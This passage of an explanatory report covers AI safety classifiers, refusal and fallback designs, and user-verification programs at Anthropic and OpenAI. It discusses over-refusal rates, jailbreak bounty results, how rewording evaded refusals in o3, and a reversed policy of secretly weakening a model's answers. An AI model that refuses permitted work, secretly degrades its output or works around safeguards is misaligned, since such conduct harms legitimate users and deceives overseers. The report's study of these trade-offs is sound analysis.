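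### The 2026 redesign

Some answers look harmless unless they are read alongside the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation. This made the system harder to bypass but took 50% more computing power.

The classifiers were arranged in a cascade to reduce compute. A small classifier screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to a larger, more accurate one. The first classifier can be oversensitive because its false positives lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

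After the last change, the first check needed almost no extra computation. As a language model processes text, it produces large sets of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Because the main model has already computed the activations, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs only about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe and the separate classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so combining their scores works better than using either alone.

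In the final system, a probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores. The table compares the successive designs. A "serious flaw" here is an attack that got more than five of eight dangerous questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious flaws per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
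|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost has fallen sharply. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in robustness is less certain than the table makes it look. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious flaw in roughly 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but if flaws turn up at random, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, which is encouraging, but the bounty program also failed to find one for the two-stage cascade, and expert testers outside the program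 later found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on which earlier system is used for comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Compared with the older system in the table, which refused 0.073% of traffic, the drop is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

Refusal rates depend on how much the rules restrict, as well as on the technology. The final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked only for content related to weapons of mass destruction. Fable 5's classifiers build on the same work, but at launch they covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic said they triggered in under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but Fable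 5 users were clearly far more likely to be blocked. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

### Where the lines run in cybersecurity

Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 divide cybersecurity into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
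| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that existing tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
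| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some false positives |

Defenders regularly practise some of the techniques classed as prohibited use, such as evading detection software, to check that their own defences hold. Anthropic still prohibits these techniques because attackers gain much more from them than defenders do.

Who is asking matters most in the high-risk dual use category. A penetration tester differs from a criminal in having the system owner's permission, which a classifier can't confirm, so Fable 5 blocks both. On its Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic blocks both high-risk dual use and prohibited use by default, but an ordinary application to the Cyber Verification Program can lift only the block on high-risk dual use.

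Anthropic applies marginal risk directly to vulnerabilities. If many available models can find a flaw, the company would rather let Fable 5 find it too, so that the owner can fix it. It wants to block only the discovery of flaws that no other widely available model could find. The set of flaws to block therefore changes whenever a competitor releases a better model, and the classifier will need retraining. A classifier would also probably struggle to apply the rule to a request alone, since a programmer who asks for a code review doesn't know how obscure the flaws will be. Scoring the answer helps, because by then the model has begun to describe what it found.

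The categories don't reliably predict which requests the classifiers will interrupt. The Fable 5 list puts reverse engineering malware (taking it apart to learn how it works) under benign use. Yet in October 2026, Anthropic warned users of its generally available models that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis. The company may have changed its rules in between, or the analysis may look too much like writing malware.

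### The rewrite of Fable 5's biology rules

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. In June 2026, the company began blocking much more, saying that it had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research and that its models had become better at practical scientific work.

One test involved adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic's most capable models outperformed specialised protein models without training for the task. That ability could speed up work on gene therapy, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

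In its formal risk assessment, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons. But it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

The first filter was also broad because blocking nearly everything about biology is easier than teaching a classifier to distinguish a question about a blood test from one about a toxin experiment. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so programmers and lawyers got Fable 5 in June, while people with biology questions got answers from a weaker model.

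On August 7, Anthropic announced a replacement. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the constitution and describing harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. They generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. The new rules allowed everyday health questions, such as what a lab result or symptom means, and learning biology in an educational context. They also allowed more clinical work by healthcare professionals.

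In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, so the update helped nurses a good deal but drug developers very little. The company said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In its current guidance, it still doesn't recommend Fable 5.2 for either.

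The 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, including some blocks that Anthropic intended. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 old fallbacks were for restricted research and all 100 remain. Total fallbacks would fall to 150, while unintended fallbacks would fall from 900 to 50, a cut of about 94%. If restricted research made up a smaller share of the total, the cut in unintended fallbacks would be closer to 85%.

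More importantly, Anthropic didn't publish the share of dangerous requests that the old and new classifiers miss. The company says that the new classifier distinguishes better between harmless and dual-use requests, and that the company also moved the boundary to allow more. Better discrimination reduces over-refusal without making the system less safe, but moving the boundary reduces the safety margin. Without the miss rates, outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed to the reduction in over-refusal. Precision does seem to have improved. By September 2026 Anthropic counted biology among the areas where its false-positive rates were lowest, while it told users to expect frequent fallbacks in cybersecurity.

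### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless requests, because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose that a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous. The classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

- dangerous requests flagged: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- harmless requests flagged: 0.005 × 999,980 ≈ 5,000
- share of flags that are right: 19 / 5,019 ≈ 0.4%

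If the false-positive rate falls by 85%, to 0.075%, and nothing else changes, the classifier still catches 19 dangerous requests but flags only about 750 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct rises more than sixfold, to about 2.5%, and 4,250 fewer harmless requests are blocked, but more than 97% of flags are still false.

Catching more of the dangerous requests would barely change this. If the classifier in the first example caught all 20, the share of correct flags would still be about 0.4%. For half the flags to be right, a classifier that caught 19 of the 20 could wrongly flag only 19 of the 999,980 harmless requests, or about one in 53,000.

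The figure of 20 dangerous requests is invented, and no provider could count the real ones without a perfect classifier. Published figures still support the same conclusion. At the rates that Cunningham and colleagues measured, about 55,000 of every million requests would go to the second classifier, and about 500 would be refused. Even if those 500 included all 20 dangerous requests, only 4% of the refusals would be correct.

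Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a request is flagged. In the second example, the provider blocks about 39 harmless requests for every dangerous one it stops. That may be justified if the dangerous request could contribute to an epidemic and the people who made the harmless ones lose little. But a flag with a 2.5% chance of being right is poor grounds for closing somebody's account or calling the police. Human reviewers can look for better evidence if there are enough of them. At five minutes per flag, one reviewer would need about 417 hours to check 5,000 flags and about 63 hours to check 750.

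## What happens when a request is flagged

Because most flagged requests are harmless, the response to a flag mostly affects honest users. For example, a classifier might flag a technician's question about why a virus culture keeps dying. The simplest response is to refuse, but then the user gets no answer. A provider can instead leave out the operational detail, pass the request to a weaker model, or answer in full and keep a record for later review.

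| Response | What the technician receives | What an attacker with the same question receives |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | An apology, perhaps with a reason | The same, and confirmation that the topic is restricted |
| General answer | Common reasons why cultures fail, but no procedure for fixing this one | Background that a textbook would also give |
| Weaker model's answer | A full attempt at a diagnosis, with a higher chance of missing the cause | The same attempt |
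| Full answer with extra logging | The best diagnosis available | The same diagnosis, and a risk that a reviewer notices |

Logging doesn't stop anyone from using an answer, so providers combine it with the other responses. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, whether or not a classifier flags it, and says it will use the records only for safety. The records can help the company detect attacks spread over many requests and find false positives.

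### How OpenAI trains safe completions

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to comply with a request if it seemed safe and refuse if it seemed harmful. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can go wrong in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked o3, a model trained this way, for the electrical specifications for igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 answered in full and recommended components when they worded the request like an engineering problem, but refused when they opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although both versions asked for the same information.

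OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method called safe completions, which applies safety limits to the answer rather than to the request. The model learns to help as much as it can within those limits. When the fireworks request was phrased as an engineering question, GPT-5 withheld the figures but pointed to fireworks safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template with no numbers. A licensed fireworks technician would get less help from GPT-5 than from o3, but more than a refusal would give.

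To train the new model, OpenAI first gives an existing model a request along with the safety rules for that topic, and records its reasoning and answer. It then trains the new model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so it learns to apply the rules from memory. The examples include full answers to harmless requests, high-level answers to restricted ones, and refusals that give a reason and suggest alternatives.

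The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. One scoring model rates how well an answer follows the safety rules, from s = 0 for a severe violation to s = 1 for full compliance. Another rates its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives and a clear explanation. The reward is the product:

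r = h × s

Invented scores for a dual-use request show how this works.

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General explanation with a few risky specifics | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Dangerous instructions get no reward however helpful they are, and a bare refusal gets little. But the last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores. A mild violation increases the reward whenever it raises helpfulness by a factor of more than 1/s, which here is 1.25. OpenAI describes the aim as strict adherence to the rules, and whether the reward achieves that depends largely on how harshly the safety scorer treats borderline answers.

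OpenAI also rewrote its rules on wrongdoing. Previously, the model was supposed to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice or instructions. It should now consider whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so it may give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods but no usable procedure. If a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should still refuse to give even general information that it would give anyone else.

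### What the comparison with refusal training found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The first pair were experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The second pair were o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in many other ways. Another model graded the answers for safety, and graded the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

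In the controlled pair, safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts means less than its size suggests, because a bare refusal scores 1 by definition, while a refusal with a safety warning scores 2, even if the user wanted neither.

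The production models differed more. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points more often on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of its unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But in the controlled pair, safe completions only matched refusal training on biological safety, though they raised helpfulness by about half a point. Much of GPT-5's gain in biological safety may therefore come from its other improvements.

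Human reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's rules, also judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, with the rest tied. The evidence best supports the claim that safe completions give users more help without making answers less safe. The evidence that they prevent more harm is weaker, and the study didn't test whether someone could assemble a dangerous procedure from many safe answers.

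Safe completion also provides no way to distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker. Both get the general part of the answer, which reduces the harm from over-refusal, but a researcher who needs the operational part still doesn't get it.

### What later OpenAI models do

OpenAI kept largely the same approach for GPT-5.2, according to its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both safely completing unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones.

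Outright refusal remains important in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, so the same question can get a general answer on one account and a refusal on another. OpenAI has therefore gone back to judging the user as well as the output.

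*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method for adding an explanation and constructive alternatives to a model's refusals without changing which requests it refuses.

Safety classifiers can also interrupt an OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a flagged request may trigger a second automated check, which delays the answer. If the answer passes, the user receives it as normal, so a false positive that the second check corrects causes only a delay. If it doesn't pass, the product may withhold it.

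### How the fallback in Fable 5 works

OpenAI was using a fallback months before Fable 5 came out. In early 2026, according to its *Cyber Safety*, it began rerouting suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) describes a user noticing on February 12 that the model had become slower and felt different, and finding GPT-5.2 named in the software's logs without a reason. OpenAI was adding notices to its products one by one, and later gave some users a choice. During extra safety checks on GPT-5.6, a message offered a retry with a faster model that might be less capable.

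Anthropic's main response to a flagged request on Fable 5 is fallback, which means sending the request to another model. At launch, requests flagged by the new classifiers went to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic now uses Opus 5 for biology and chemistry but still sends offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Requests that try to extract Fable 5's private reasoning get no fallback.

Claude app users see a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, so one flagged question can lower the quality of answers to later, unrelated questions. Switching back may not help, because the classifiers reread the whole conversation and can flag the original question again. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or choose a weaker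 model.

Developers who use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal by default. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response is marked as a refusal and usually names the category, such as "cyber" or "bio", with a short explanation. Developers can have the system retry automatically on a weaker model, in which case the response names the model that answered. If a classifier interrupts an answer that is already streaming to the user, the weaker model continues from the text Fable 5 has written so far.

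Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, but that figure is an average over all users and a poor guide to how often people in restricted fields see one. If 4 in every 100 sessions belonged to biologists, and all 4 fell back and no others did, the figure would still be 96%. The early classifiers also flagged people well outside professional biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a downgrade, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

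### Whether the weaker model's answer is safe enough

A fallback is based on the assumption that the weaker model can't do much harm with the same request. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 in biology and "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user". That comparison doesn't establish how much help Opus 5 gives.

The best argument for the assumption is that anyone can use Opus directly. An attacker whose request falls back to Opus gets nothing they couldn't have got by choosing Opus themselves, so the fallback adds almost no risk beyond that of releasing Opus. Opus also has its own classifiers, which may block the request again. An answer that Fable 5 has already begun is a partial exception, because its opening may contain something that Opus would not have produced.

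The Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5 fits this argument, because Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could do the same work. Sending those requests to Opus 4.8 would have made little difference to an attacker or an honest programmer. A fallback matters most when the stronger model can do something the weaker one can't, which is also when honest experts lose the most.

The assumption also needs checking whenever the fallback model changes. Flagged biology requests moved from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic hasn't explained why flagged cybersecurity requests stayed on Opus 4.8, but presumably Opus 5 is too capable in that field.

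Whether a fallback is more useful than a safe completion depends on the task. A programmer with a bug in a login page would probably prefer working code from Opus to general advice from a better model. Neither is much use to a drug developer whose problem only Fable 5 can solve, and the remedy in that case is an exemption for vetted users.

### The dispute over hidden limits

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it also limited help with developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them or designing AI chips. It disclosed this on page 13 of the 319-page system card, the document that describes the model's safety tests. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, quoted the original passage in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Unlike the other safeguards, these "will not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would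 not fall back to another model. Instead, Anthropic would make its answers less effective, by one of several methods:

- changing the prompt that the model receives
- adding steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activations in a chosen direction
- making a small change to the model through extra training

Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to enforce the ban against those most willing to break it. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

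Anthropic explained why it had kept the limits secret in a later statement, which *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can target a narrower set of requests, so the company could release it quickly and expect few false positives.

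Lambert objected mainly to the concealment. He found the visible filters frustrating but thought Anthropic was entitled to use them. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without his knowledge "categorically misaligned", and asked why the company hadn't also used a classifier and a downgrade for AI research. Understanding AI reported that critics also feared the limits would stop academics from benchmarking the model or doing research in the public interest. A tester who unknowingly measured a weakened model would publish the wrong score.

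Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He said this would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said the limits would hamper people developing AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in a public post that the policy strengthened the case that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

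Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Users would now see when a flagged request about frontier model development fell back to Opus 4.8, and API users would get a reason for each refusal. On June 11 the company revised its *System Card* (2026) and recorded the change in the changelog. Lambert welcomed the speed of the correction but said it didn't fully restore trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals, which shows that making them visible does little to answer Howard's objection.

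### What secrecy gains and costs

Anthropic was right that visible limits are easier to probe. If one rewording in 200 gets past a visible block, the attacker knows as soon as a normal answer arrives. With a hidden limit, the attacker gets 200 answers and must work out which is any good. For some engineering tasks that could take an expensive training run, but for others, such as making a piece of code run faster, a quick test might expose the bad answers, so secrecy would only slow the attacker down.

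An honest user has the same difficulty and less reason to look for hidden weakening. A researcher who gets poor advice about a training pipeline can't tell whether the model made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic weakened the answer. The limits may have affected only 3 requests in 10,000, but nobody working in the field could rule them out for any particular answer. The launch figures couldn't help either, because a session with hidden weakening would have counted among the 95% with no fallback.

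A user who doesn't know about a limit can't report it as a mistake, choose another model or appeal. Anthropic uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to make its safeguards more precise, but it would have received almost none about the hidden limits. Without those reports, outsiders had no way to check Anthropic's claim that false positives would be rare.

After the reversal, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. By September, it counted frontier model development among the categories with the fewest false positives. If its measurements are right, hiding the safeguard saved the company at most about three months of work on a visible one.

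Providers can also make probing more expensive without hiding the block. Anthropic charges API customers for refused requests about biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, even when the model has written nothing, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Cybersecurity refusals are free if they arrive before any output. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 refused prompts of 400 tokens each would cost $40, which would hardly deter a serious attacker, though longer prompts would cost more. Biologists whose legitimate requests are refused by mistake pay the same rate.

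### Notices and appeals

Users often can't tell from a notice which part of their request caused the problem. OpenAI says that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean the user broke its rules. It suggests retrying with a narrower request that focuses on defence or prevention and leaves out unnecessary exploit or laboratory details. An honest user may get a useful answer this way. An attacker can follow the same advice, but if the new request omits the dangerous details, the answer should be less dangerous.

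Neither company's help pages describe a formal way to appeal a single block. Anthropic asks users to send feedback if a block seems unrelated to its restricted topics or keeps interrupting legitimate work. OpenAI offers a thumbs-down button and asks users whose harmless requests are repeatedly blocked to send support the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. This feedback may improve the classifier later, but it doesn't get the user an immediate answer.

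Users have more recourse when a provider acts against their account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells API customers to contact support if they want access restored before a seven-day restriction ends. Users can appeal account warnings through a form. A reply to the OpenAI forum post *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email* recommended the form to horiyuko157, who had received a warning after ordinary web design work.

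## Checking who is asking

A virologist whose ordinary work falls inside a restricted category gains little from rewording a request or reporting the block as a mistake, because the block is deliberate. To lift it safely, the provider needs evidence from outside the conversation about the virologist. Wybitul set out a general design for this in 2025, and the programs that OpenAI and Anthropic opened in 2026 share much of its logic.

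### Matching credentials to categories of knowledge

In Wybitul's design, a provider refuses dual-use requests by default and opens particular categories of knowledge to users who pass a check. With help from experts in each field, the provider decides in advance how to group sensitive topics by subject and risk, and which credential opens each group. Wybitul gives this example for pathogen biology:

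| Risk level | Example content | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique | Identity check |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

The experts could start from biosafety levels, which laboratories use to match their precautions to the danger of an organism. But growing a dangerous pathogen takes several kinds of knowledge, such as where to get it, how to cultivate and purify it, and how to run specialised equipment. So the experts would rate each kind separately, by how often people use it for harmless and harmful work. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent because it controls the weapons' precursors as well as the weapons. Wybitul concedes that some dangerous projects may require only knowledge that harmless work also needs.

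The example shows how hard the sorting would be. It puts viral surface proteins in the top category, so a student studying textbook immunology would need a biosafety certificate. Under NIST's draft profiles, the same student would probably need only a basic identity check.

Once the categories exist, the system has to recognise them in the model's answers. Wybitul considers three ways to do this. A provider could train separate models, each lacking some of the restricted knowledge, and send each user to the right one. An attacker can't extract knowledge that a model never learned, but the provider might have to maintain dozens of models. Classifiers like Anthropic's would be much easier to deploy, but they have to work fast, so they are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit the difference.

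The third option, Wybitul's own proposal, stores each category of knowledge in a separate part of one model, called an expert module. The developer first removes the restricted knowledge from a model, then trains a new model to imitate the cleaned one. During this training, examples about virology change only the virology module, so that module holds the virology knowledge. When a question calls for virology, the model activates the module, and software outside the model checks whether the user has the credential. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid detection would lose access to the knowledge.

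If an answer clearly belongs to a restricted category, the system refuses and tells the user which credential would give access to it. If it is unclear whether the answer belongs to one, the system can let the model write it, but log the exchange in more detail and review the answer before releasing it. The provider can also tighten restrictions on users who repeatedly break the rules.

### What the checks would cost

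Wybitul argues that access controls can reduce over-refusal without leaving honest users worse off. If a provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, users who don't provide them get the same refusal as before. This remains safe as long as the checks stop nearly all attackers. Reducing under-refusal is harder on users, because the provider has to restrict answers that anyone can now get.

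Wybitul puts the one-time price of a commercial identity check at under $2 per user, though prices at the cited service start at $2. Either way, checking 100,000 users would cost roughly $200,000, which a large provider could easily afford. Wybitul doesn't estimate the cost of checking biosafety certificates from dozens of countries, which would probably require trained staff.

To estimate the inconvenience, Wybitul imagined a badly calibrated system that required verification for every question about pathogens. The data came from the Anthropic Economic Index, a set of one million anonymised conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans, grouped by topic. Topics containing word fragments such as "virus", "microb" or "infect" made up 0.85% of the total. Wybitul treats this as an upper bound because a real system would restrict far fewer questions.

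The figure is approximate. The search terms omitted "vaccine" and "toxin" but included "neuro" and "cell", which bring in biology unrelated to pathogens. The dataset also leaves out business and API customers, who may include more professional biologists. All biology made up 2.98% of the conversations, so the imagined system would interrupt more than a quarter of biology conversations.

Much of the design remains untested. When Wybitul wrote, nobody had shown that any of the three methods could sort answers into risk categories, and the expert modules existed only in theory. The paper also does not measure how many attackers an identity check would deter. Wybitul suggests that providers measure the loss of usefulness in partial rollouts before a full launch.

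### Exemptions for established customers

Anthropic was already exempting some customers from its classifiers in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with new protections against biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the exemptions were for organisations that already had an established relationship with the company. Anthropic checked that each organisation was legitimate, had basic security measures and had complied with Anthropic's usage policy. It could switch the classifiers back on if it suspected misuse. A laboratory new to Anthropic would have lacked both the relationship and the record of compliance.

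Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) considers whether an attacker could exploit an exemption by winning approval or by stealing an approved customer's API key, the secret code that lets software use the account. The company thought both unlikely. It vetted applicants by hand, monitored their use, and hired outside firms to look for leaked keys, including on black markets. The report supports its claims about the classifiers with thousands of hours of testing, but supports its confidence in the vetting only with reasoning.

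OpenAI took a similar approach in biology with its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. The program was for select institutions that already had service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considered their biosafety and security controls before granting access.

### How an individual applies to Daybreak

The programs of 2026 also accept applications from people the companies don't know. For an individual security researcher, OpenAI sets out the following steps for joining Daybreak:

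1. The applicant, who must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan, signs in and opens a setup checklist.
2. They register at least two secure ways to sign in. One must be a physical security key, a small device that proves to the website that its holder is present.
3. They save their recovery keys and sign in again. OpenAI disables passwords, codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary email recovery, so anyone who loses every key may lose the account.
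4. They verify their identity.
5. They choose which physical key to use for Daybreak.
6. They check the result and follow any remaining instructions.

Neither completing the steps nor buying a contract guarantees approval. OpenAI also considers the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor goes beyond safety, so an honest beginner who is no more dangerous than an honest expert may still have a weaker application because the beginner has less to contribute.

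Most of the checklist protects the account and reveals little about the applicant. A criminal can buy a security key as easily as a defender can. After approval, the key stops a thief from getting into the account by tricking its owner into typing a password. OpenAI requires existing individual users to meet the same standard by October 1, 2026. Individuals can apply only for the lower of Daybreak's two tiers, because OpenAI reserves the higher one for approved organisations.

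### How organisations apply to Anthropic

Anthropic runs its Cyber Verification Program mainly through organisations, although individuals can apply for the lowest tier with a government photo ID and, if asked, a live selfie. An organisation's owner or administrator submits one application with its legal name, address and registration number, and describes the team's security work. Anthropic then asks for more at each level:

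| Tier | Who can apply | Further requirements | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Organisations attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys at least every seven days | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Stronger security attestations, including background checks, and proof of experience | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand |
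| Specialized Access | Organisations | Further device controls, authority to test critical systems, and an explanation of what the tier below doesn't allow | None |

From December 15, 2026, Defense Access also requires sign-in methods that resist phishing and no longer allows long-lived API keys.

The proof of experience required for Red Team Access depends on the type of applicant. A firm that tests other companies' security needs one recognised credential, such as accreditation from the industry body CREST or recent public credit for discovering a software flaw. A smaller firm without one can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference. A company's in-house team must document its security program, name its leader and confirm that somebody with authority over the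 systems approves each test in advance.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with an independent source, such as a public registry. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough, presumably because an applicant can write anything there, just as they can in a chat. In effect, Anthropic relies on vetting that CREST and similar bodies have already done.

The security attestations are weaker evidence because they are the organisation's own word. Anthropic can enforce some of the controls. For example, a workspace in its developer console stays inactive until its API key settings comply. But Anthropic has to trust a customer that says it ran background checks.

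### Biology programs

OpenAI is stricter about who may apply in biology. It has one program for its mainline models and another for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life sciences models, and neither accepts applications from individuals.

For the mainline models, OpenAI requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. A cancer centre that wants help with tumour genetics would easily meet the last requirement, unlike a marketing agency that wants to culture viruses. To address insider risk, the danger that an employee will misuse legitimate access, the terms call for channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as regular access reviews, and a named person to oversee use. Customers who suspect misuse must tell OpenAI within 24 hours.

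These conditions make the institution a second monitor. OpenAI sees only what a scientist types, but a laboratory manager may notice that the scientist has ordered materials for an unapproved project.

OpenAI has loosened the rules on who can use GPT-Rosalind since its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* announced the model for qualified customers in April 2026. At first, only vetted enterprise customers in the United States could use it, including Amgen and Moderna, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. Tarre's (2026) *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* reported that by June, eligible organisations worldwide could apply, and those without an Enterprise account could work in a space that OpenAI managed.

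OpenAI's *Request access*, the application page for the research preview, lists three principles for admission, which are research with a clear public benefit, strong governance, and tight control over who can use the model. Applicants also complete a government ID check. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an authorised member then verifies the organisation and explains the research, and OpenAI decides which of two tiers it qualifies for. A verified owner or administrator must then accept the terms and authorise activation, so an ordinary employee can't get access without the organisation's knowledge.

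Anthropic opened its access route for biology later. In August 2026, it said in *Expanding support for scientists* that it was working with the US government on giving life sciences professionals access to its strongest models, and that it had enrolled the first participants. Researchers can now apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's description of Mythos 5.2.

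### What each kind of evidence proves

An identity check links an account to a person, which gives investigators a trail to follow. Wybitul expects this to deter some attackers. The check does not show what work the person does. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that Anthropic accepts passports, driver's licences and national identity cards but not student IDs or employee badges. Anthropic's *Identity verification* states that an outside company, Persona, runs the check and collects and holds the images users submit.

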